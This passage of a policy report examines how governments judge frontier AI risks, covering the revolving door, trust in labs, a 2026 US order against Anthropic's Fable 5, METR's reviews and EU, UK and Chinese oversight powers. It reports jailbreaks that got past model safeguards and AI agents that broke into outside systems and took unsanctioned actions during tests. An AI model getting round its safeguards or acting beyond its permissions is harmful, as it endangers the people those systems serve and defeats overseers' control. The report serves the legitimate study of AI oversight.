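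It is harder to establish how common such favours are. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used published CVs to trace the careers of US bank regulators. When enforcement was intense, more regulators left for private jobs and more people joined the regulatory agencies. This fits poorly with the idea that regulators earn jobs by being lenient. The paper's preferred explanation is that banks pay for expertise in complicated rules. By contrast, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers.

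AI testers may resemble the patent examiners more closely, because each case concerns one company's product and nearly all the best-paying employers are companies they test. A ban on joining only the lab they tested most recently would leave most of that temptation in place. But a year's ban on joining any lab could cost a specialist more than a million dollars, and many would refuse the government job. It would also rule out secondments, since a secondee is supposed to go back to their lab.

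Evidence from banking gives some support to mixing people with different backgrounds. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many US banks, and *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared their ratings of the same banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The study attributed the gap partly to the weight state supervisors gave to local economic conditions and partly to differences in resources, and found no support for the revolving door as the cause. A second team can therefore catch problems that the first excuses, even when nobody has a personal conflict of interest. For AI, CAISI and UK AISI could test the same safeguards separately and compare results only after each had written up its own.

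Even career technical staff, the obvious long-term answer, can be captured by the companies they oversee. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor, to review its supervision. He found that its examiners, many of whom worked on site at the banks, had become too deferential to them. The examiners depended on the banks for information and did not want to spoil the relationship. Government testers who need a lab's permission to use its unreleased models are in a similar position, wherever they worked before.

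Nobody appears to have measured how any of these rules affect the accuracy of AI testing, and too few careers are on record to settle the question. The banking and patent studies suggest that a future employer or a daily working relationship may be as much a source of bias as a former employer.

A government that cannot remove every conflict of interest can still ask conflicted people to design tests for others to run, instead of relying on their conclusions. If a former Anthropic engineer had told Bessent on 12 June that Amazon's finding was harmless, Bessent would have had little more reason to believe the engineer than to believe Amodei, who said the same. But the engineer could also have suggested giving the same tasks to GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 and explained how to score the results. A colleague who had never worked for a lab could then have run the comparison that evening.

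## When does trust in people take the place of evidence?

Officials with an hour to decide cannot check most of what they hear, so they give some people's word more weight than others'. This is often sensible, because someone who has been right before is more likely to be right again. It goes wrong when officials judge a claim by who made it even though they could have checked it, or when their opinion of the speaker has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

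### Why relying on people can be reasonable

Imagine that a cloud provider and a start-up have each sent the government ten warnings about dangerous products. Officials checked every warning and found that the cloud provider was right nine times and the start-up five times. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one success and one failure to each record. A new warning from the cloud provider then has a 10 in 12 chance of being right (83%), and one from the start-up has a 6 in 12 chance (50%). In the earlier worked example, immediate withdrawal was the best choice when the chance that a warning was right exceeded about 67%. By that standard, officials should withdraw a model immediately if the cloud provider warns about it, but test it first if the warning comes from the start-up.

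The estimate holds only if the new warning resembles the old ones. A cloud provider that has always been right about stolen passwords may have little experience judging how much a jailbreak helps an attacker.

Repeated dealings also give a lab a reason to be honest. Suppose a lab could gain 10 units by playing down a flaw, officials' trust is worth 2 units a month to it, and officials uncover half of all such deceptions. Lying then carries an expected loss of 1 unit for each month of future dealings, so honesty pays if the lab expects to work with the same officials for more than 10 months. If officials uncover only a tenth of deceptions, the threshold rises to 50 months. An agency whose leaders change every few months, as CAISI's did in 2026, therefore gives labs less reason to be honest. This incentive also disappears if officials distrust a lab whatever it does, because the lab then has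 no trust to lose.

Some facts reach outsiders only in confidence. METR (2026) sorts what it knows about AI companies into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which company built it, and they use a codename for it. A lab that feared leaks would probably not let outsiders see such a model. But an official who learns about one in confidence cannot show colleagues the evidence, so they have to trust the official.

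Companies can also try to earn trust by making sacrifices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces an exchange from October in which Amodei defended Anthropic's record against criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI. Amodei cited the company's support for SB 53, strict biological safeguards, delay of Mythos, refusal to sell to companies based in China and clash with the Pentagon. A sacrifice is better evidence of a company's motives than a promise, unless the company had little choice, which Mowshowitz suspects was true in several of these cases.

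Good motives do not make a company's statements accurate. One of Calvin's complaints concerned a letter to Congress in which Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. The company later retreated from that explanation. Legislators who had believed the letter because they admired Anthropic's stand on SB 53 would have been misled.

### From the Pentagon dispute to the April thaw

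Amodei counted the clash in Anthropic's favour, but it had made some officials hostile to the company. Relations were already poor. Herrera and Nolan report that in October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", having earlier called it "woke".

The Pentagon asked for a new contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out using them for mass surveillance within the United States or to control autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's wording would have left decisions about lawful military use to the government, while Anthropic's would have let a supplier veto some of them. When the talks failed, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received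 before. The label kept Anthropic's models out of the armed forces and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

According to the published accounts, the label came from the argument over contract terms, which was unrelated to how well Anthropic's safeguards work. An official who saw only the label might well have assumed that someone had found a security defect in the company's products.

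Relations improved in April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios reported that Bessent joined a meeting between Amodei and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. A Trump adviser said beforehand that the aim was to hear Amodei out and find a way forward. Both sides tried to keep Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon separate from its dealings with other departments. Several agencies, including the Treasury, wanted Mythos for their own defences, and one US official said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic.

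The thaw is evidence that some of the administration had not made up its mind about the company. It also shows how much access could depend on having something officials wanted. Another official complained to Axios that "they're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government." A lab with equally important safety findings but no model the Treasury needed might not have got the meeting.

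### The widened list of Mythos users

Anthropic's own conduct caused the next setback. It had first given Mythos to 12 launch partners and then, in consultation with US security agencies, to about 40 more American software companies. Later it gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, which the administration approved. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more.

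One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The White House told Axios that the company had direct links to the Chinese Communist Party, but it has published no evidence of them. Some news accounts named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China".

The White House also told Axios that, a couple of weeks before the Fable 5 order, it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter. A source close to the company said Anthropic cut off the firm's access without any such threat. Either way, Anthropic acted on a request about one customer, and its side says it did so quickly.

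Officials had a better reason for distrust here than in the Pentagon dispute. They had approved a specific list of partners, then learned that Anthropic had extended it by almost half. It is unclear whether Anthropic had agreed to seek approval for additions, but an official could fairly conclude that its partner list was not a reliable guide to who had access to Mythos. That conclusion is relevant to how well Anthropic controlled access to the unrestricted model, but much less relevant to whether Amazon's technique made the restricted model dangerous.

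### Whose claims officials believed in June

By the time of Jassy's warning on 11 June, Anthropic had a mixed reputation in Washington and Amazon had a good one. CNAS quotes the administration calling its source a "highly credible trusted partner". Amazon had earned some of that trust, since it was one of the launch partners for Mythos, so its researchers knew the underlying model, and it had invested heavily in the company it was reporting.

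Amazon's credibility was good evidence that its researchers had got the outputs they described, and Anthropic did not deny that they had. But it was not enough to show whether those outputs gave attackers anything new. If the NSA audited the finding before the order, as eWeek reported, officials did not simply take Amazon's word that the bypass worked.

Personal standing also helped determine how the warning reached the government. It went to Bessent, although he does not oversee AI testing. A source told Axios that companies and operators of critical infrastructure trust him as "a sober actor". An independent researcher with the same prompts would probably not have reached a cabinet member the same day.

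Anthropic's claims received the opposite treatment. Officials had reason to discount its assurance that the flaw was minor, but they could have checked its claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same work. Neither side has described anyone doing so that afternoon. Anthropic also enlisted an outside cybersecurity expert, but Axios reports that the administration viewed the expert as a "radical Democrat" and that praise from Chris Krebs, a former official whom Trump had fired, made matters worse. The expert's politics had no bearing on whether the claim about GPT-5.5 was true.

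Several officials and people close to them explained the crisis in terms of manners and loyalty. One source said Anthropic and the administration "speak in different languages" and that the company had failed to appreciate their ideological differences. An official said some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and now felt betrayed. A third person thought a change of attitude might be the solution, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

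Some of this is relevant to security. A company that dismisses one warning may also be slow to act on the next, which could be more serious, so Amodei's reaction on 12 June gave officials some evidence about the risk of leaving his model online, while his politics and his fluency in the administration's language did not. The quotations mix the two, and because the speakers are anonymous, it is impossible to tell how much each influenced the order.

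### The officials' reply

The administration denied that dislike was a factor. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was completely unrelated, although the same poor communication had shown up in both disputes. The official added, "Our number one priority is innovation but our hands were tied." Sacks wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and that the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved".

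On this account, officials acted because Fable 5 contained the most capable hacking model in the world, its safeguards had failed, and Anthropic would not fix them. Later events fit that explanation fairly well. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days of mostly technical work, and Anthropic made no public concession on the Pentagon contract. OpenAI also had to limit its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, although Altman was on good enough terms with Trump to sit beside him at the G7 summit on 17 June.

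OpenAI received a request before a launch, whereas Anthropic received a legal order three days after one. Transformer argued that the government's fraught relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or trying to crush a company they disliked. Officials could have reduced that doubt by explaining their technical reasons in their letter to Anthropic.

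### Would officials have acted against another company?

The best test of the officials' explanation would be to give them the same evidence about a company they liked. The nearest real case is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for it. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

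This led to no known withdrawal, although GPT-5.5 was a capable model. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that UK AISI had found it comparable to Claude Mythos and that anyone could use it. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak was also far broader than the one Amazon reported. But the cases differ in other ways, most of which give officials a possible reason to treat Fable 5 more strictly.

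| | GPT-5.5, April | Fable 5, June | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the jailbreak | Universal for cyber requests | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Strengthens it |
| Capability behind the safeguards | Comparable to Mythos Preview | Mythos 5, a later model | Weakens it |
| Source of the report | A British testing body | The chief executive of a major US company | Weakens it, since US officials may not have known about April |
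| Company's response | Several updates | Refusal, according to Sacks; Anthropic's side denies this | Weakens it if Sacks is right |
| Other security worries | None that the accounts of the test mention | Suspected Chinese access to Mythos | Weakens it |
| Federal policy | No order on frontier models yet | An order ten days old | Weakens it slightly |

Capability matters most. UK AISI compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, but Fable 5 runs on the stronger Mythos 5. No published test appears to compare Mythos 5 directly with GPT-5.5, so the size of Mythos 5's lead is uncertain. If the lead is large, a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards could matter more than a large one in GPT-5.5's.

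The comparison is only weak evidence that dislike of Anthropic was decisive in June, as a rough calculation shows. Someone might start out thinking there was a 50% chance that it was. They might also think officials were 95% likely to leave GPT-5.5 alone if dislike was decisive, and still 60% likely to if it was not, given the differences in the table. Bayes' rule then raises their estimate to only about 61%.

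Anthropic's system card, published with Fable 5 on 9 June, already disclosed how far UK AISI had got against the safeguards. The government issued no order until 12 June, the day after Jassy called Bessent. Officials presumably had the same opinion of Anthropic on all four days, so that opinion cannot explain the timing. They may have responded to who the messenger was, or to the form of the message, since a report with working examples is easier to grasp than a passage in a long technical document. The NSA also reportedly pushed for controls before the launch, which suggests that some officials needed no messenger.

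Testers could guard against both kinds of favouritism by sending officials graded results with the companies' names removed. There are so few frontier models that officials could often guess which model it was, but they would still have to decide how serious the results were before discussing whose model had produced them.

### Capture by the companies that know most

Too much trust in a company can be as harmful as too little. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how a lack of knowledge leads to regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own benefit at the public's expense. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for experts, and in AI many of those experts work at large technology companies with an interest in the outcome.

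For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how industry influences AI policy in the United States. The experts worried mainly that this influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals too heavily. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials work on), 13 mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned what the paper calls cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people whose standing impresses them.

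These numbers measure which channels experts consider important, but not how often capture occurs or whether it changed any particular rule. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a separate study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, looked for signs of capture in news articles about major international AI events. It identified 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is also an imperfect measure because it misses influence that nobody notices.

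In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through public comments alone, by flooding them with technical information.

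That result is mildly reassuring about written comments, but citation counts do not measure influence. A company with private access to officials may have less need to submit evidence in public. Agencies must generally consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and anyone can read most of them. Officials had no similar duty to publish what Jassy told Bessent or what Amodei said in reply.

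The June order looks nothing like the weak regulation that most of the interviewed experts feared. Even so, cultural capture through status is a possible but unproven explanation for how quickly Jassy's warning reached the cabinet. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule that suits one group does not by itself prove capture. Similarly, an order that hurts a disliked company does not by itself prove hostility, because the order may be justified.

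Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research independently of industry, and setting stricter transparency and ethics requirements. Officials with more expertise of their own would depend less on what Amazon and Anthropic tell them.

### Can outside review replace trust?

An independent reviewer seems to free officials from choosing between trusting a company and trusting its accusers. METR has tested this idea more than anyone else, with three reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

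The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intend. Its eight claims included that the models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

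In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR. They saw only the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

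The reviewers of Anthropic's report guessed that the company was right that the risk was low as of July. This was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and the reviewers gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

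An official who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would misunderstand the review. The reviewers accepted the company's conclusion but thought the company had not shown it to be true, and their own reason for accepting it weakens as models become more capable. METR (2026) had said much the same in May about an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, agreeing that the risk was very low but finding the evidence for that inadequate.

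METR had much more access for its two November publications. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because such a speedup is a warning sign that future models might arrive faster than anyone could make them safe.

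The access revealed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it had written privately. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was accelerating research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

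Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it, in place of trusting Anthropic.

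Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it reviews, and has only the access that Anthropic chooses to allow. The article quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's evidence counts in its favour, but people can criticise their friends' methods and still overlook the same problems their friends do.

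Anthropic has since loosened its control. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), in October it gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Amodei had compared such arrangements to supervisors working inside banks, but METR, unlike bank supervisors, has no legal powers.

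More access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to speak of auditing safety claims, because companies do not yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. She wants the evidence to be open so that the field can develop standards instead of relying on private judgement. Jailbreaks are easier to audit than misalignment because testers can compare models directly.

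A reviewer with access to several labs could also help officials treat companies alike. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On 12 June, such a reviewer could have told Bessent how Mythos 5 compared with GPT-5.5, so he would not have had to depend on Jassy or Amodei. The reviewer would have needed permission to tell him. Labs could grant that permission in advance, or Congress could remove the need for it.

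## What can governments outside the United States find out?

US officials depend on the labs for much of what they know about frontier models. Most other governments depend on the same American companies and also on the US government, which can delay or forbid the sharing of a model. According to an action plan published by the Council of the EU, companies develop frontier capabilities mainly outside the EU.

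Britain tests models by agreement with the labs. The EU has legal powers to demand information from them. Most other countries have neither, and rely on allies, press reports and whatever the companies offer.

### Who saw Mythos, and when

The announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed how much these positions differed. UK AISI tested the model and published an assessment within about a week, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. AISI found a significant leap over earlier models but could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

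Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their contacts with Anthropic. Only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks, and it had not been able to test the model, Mythos. A spokesperson for the Dutch agency said the impact of the flaws Mythos had found was "difficult to verify without technical details" (Politico, reposted by O Voo do Corvo, 2026). Unlike British ministers, who could act on their own testers' results, Dutch ministers had to rely on what Anthropic told them.

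Banks wanted to use Mythos itself to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. On 16 April, Anthropic's head for the UK said British financial institutions would get the model within a week (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026)). Six days later, an industry group that the Bank of England convenes declared the sector "prepared" for the new risks (Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026)). But at the end of May, the banks still didn't have access. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis and blamed a delay in the US administration's process (Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026)). The group may have had good reasons for its confidence, but British banks could not yet check it by running Mythos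 on their own software.

Bailey's explanation fits what the White House was doing at the time. In late April it told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies to the programme, citing security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

Japanese Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told her on 12 May that Japan's government and companies would get access to Mythos within two weeks (Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026)). A member of the US cabinet was telling a foreign government when it could use a private company's product. None of these reports explains why Japan's banks were moving ahead of Britain's.

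The European Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview without success, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). OpenAI offered the Commission its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was a useful substitute because UK AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview.

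Commission officials then travelled to San Francisco to negotiate, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The next day, Anthropic announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each partner had to meet the company's security requirements before getting the model. ENISA may not have received the model before the June shutdown. Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls*, a minor source, reported that the agency was still negotiating on 18 June.

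### What Britain gets by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Its access can be deep, and in 2025 it received unprotected models and live classifier scores. The Decoder counted at least 16 models that the institute had tested by April 2026, but only three of them were tested before their public launch.

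The public learns about some of this work. In January, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a parliamentary question about whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. He said the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Yet the institute published its Mythos assessment and, later, details of how agents had misbehaved in its own tests. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that agents using Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. The institute found no resulting harm. Neither of the institute's publications shows whether it could release a finding over a lab's objection.

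A voluntary arrangement also lets the lab refuse access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, although similar US bodies had received it, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The June 2 executive order may have contributed, because it offers the US government access to new models before other trusted partners. That would explain why American testers went first, but not why British testers had no access before the release. Narayan has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law.

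### What the EU can demand

In June, the EU could not have compelled Anthropic to explain the Amazon finding, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers, which the AI Office would normally use in order.

| Provision of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
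|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies in August; requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in October |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it and even its source code, if the information is insufficient or the office's scientific panel raises an alert | None announced |
| Article 93 | Require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |

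Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that refusing an information request is an offence in itself.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins by their agents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It is unclear whether the office then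 sent new requests or was relying on the August ones.

None of this happened quickly enough for a crisis. Twelve weeks after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, the European Commission was still collecting information. The AI Act also borrows a rule from EU product law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before the authorities impose a measure. There is an exception for urgent cases, but nobody has yet tested it on an AI model. The Commission calls technical dialogue its "first tool of choice". An EU official who needed an answer by the evening would therefore have to phone the lab, as a British official would, but the lab would know that the EU could follow up with a formal demand.

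The AI Act may not cover the models that matter most. Lawyers told Constantin that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority, and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico in April that the EU had no power over Mythos because it was not on the market. But the Commission's guidelines also count a model as on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or service in the EU. Caroli's objection is also weaker for Mythos 5, because it is the same model as Fable 5, which Anthropic sells in Europe.

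Staffing is another limit. In reply to a question about Mythos, the Commission said 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A Commission panel of 60 independent experts can help them, and on 9 October it held a special meeting about loss of control of models. Using the powers could also be expensive for Europe. The Next Web notes that Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google in July under a different law.

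Legal power can also make a lab less forthcoming. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. UK AISI cannot fine anyone, so a lab risks less by showing it a weakness. But the lab also risks little if it shares nothing, as the release of Mythos 5.1 showed.

### Relying on an ally

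Countries with neither arrangement can get information from a country that has it. On 25 May, Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share information on frontier capabilities, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Through this agreement, Australia can learn only what Britain knows and is free to share, so if a lab denies UK AISI access, both governments remain uninformed.

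### How the June shutdown looked from abroad

The letter ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals arrived at 10:21 pm London time on a Friday, and both models were off by about 3 am. Users in allied countries lost access without warning, according to the University of Surrey's announcement of a paper on the episode. Read literally, the order also covered UK AISI's testers.

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and hospitals were piloting. IAPP reported that Bruno Retaillau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quoted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying "It is never a good idea to have one option."

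A White House spokesman told Axios that the administration was balancing innovation with security concerns that affected both the United States and its allies. The Amazon finding may have been one of those shared concerns, since a jailbroken Fable 5 could have helped someone attack a French hospital as easily as an American one. That shared risk is also a reason to have told the French what the finding was.

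G7 leaders met at Evian in France a few days later, with Bessent and Lutnick accompanying Trump. Allies called for global cooperation on safety standards, according to Axios. European leaders also met Amodei and other lab executives, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists incident sharing as a main AI topic at the summit. Yet the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process in their texts. This is the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI companies, which ministers had updated in May.

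When Washington lifted the controls, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the US approach "volatile" and argued that it undercut global safety and governance. Access had returned, but allied officials had no assurance that they would hear about the next order before it took effect.

### China's powers and its line to Washington

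Chinese authorities have stronger legal powers over Chinese labs than the US government has over American ones. Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could sway public opinion. Inspectors can require the company to explain its training data and how its algorithms work, and to provide technical help. Rules from 2021 also require makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within two days.

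The generative AI measures do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public in China. A Chinese lab could therefore use its own equivalent of Mythos Preview internally without triggering them, although the state has other ways of finding out. The assessments also focus on political and other prohibited content, so they provide little information about whether a model can write exploits.

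The United States and China do not appear to have announced a dedicated line for warning each other of an AI emergency. Officials from both countries discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI safety was also on the agenda for the 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. Such talks can build familiarity, but duty officers would still need to know whom to contact in an emergency.

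Existing military lines of communication are an imperfect substitute. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If a US lab's AI agents broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government might have to decide whether it was under attack before anyone in the US government knew that a test had gone wrong.

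### The Paris Call and Germany's institute

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

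The promise might have helped with the July break-ins, because both labs responsible have now signed it. Other governments could have expected a message only once OpenAI understood what its agents had done, which took weeks. The promise would not have helped with the June shutdown, because the government that made that decision did not join.

Germany, whose cybersecurity agency could only talk to Anthropic about Mythos, is planning its own AI institute. The institute could hire testers and buy computing power, but it would still need permission to examine an unreleased American model, both from the lab and, judging by events in spring 2026, probably from the US government.

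### How much should allies see?

The American case for limiting access is strongest for the unrestricted model. Each new organization with access gives spies another place to steal the model or misuse an account, and US officials cannot easily vet staff at a foreign bank. They already suspected that one of Anthropic's foreign partners had ties to China. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, acknowledged the danger of misuse but argued that all relevant institutions should have Mythos (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)).

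Leaving allies to guess also harms the United States. As the earlier worked example showed, officials who cannot test a model should withdraw it at a much lower chance of danger than those who can. Sensible allied regulators without access will therefore sometimes block American products that a test would have cleared. If they trust the lab instead, they may leave a dangerous model available to attackers who can reach American targets from anywhere.

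Some countries may turn to Chinese models that they can download and keep. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that these would be an attractive backup for some uses. He also thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider, so allies' complaints may have little influence.

The University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. Washington would probably insist on an exception for national security, the ground for the June order. A promise to share test results and give notice of a shutdown would be easier to keep, because it would not require giving anyone a model. News of a shutdown could leak, and test results might reveal how to get past a safeguard, but the United States already trusts its closest allies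 with comparable secrets.

The US government might have benefited from such an arrangement on 12 June. UK AISI had already tested Fable 5's safeguards. If US officials had sent it Amazon's report that afternoon, its testers might have been able to tell them before midnight in London whether Amazon had found anything new.

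## What do industrial disasters and AI crisis exercises show?

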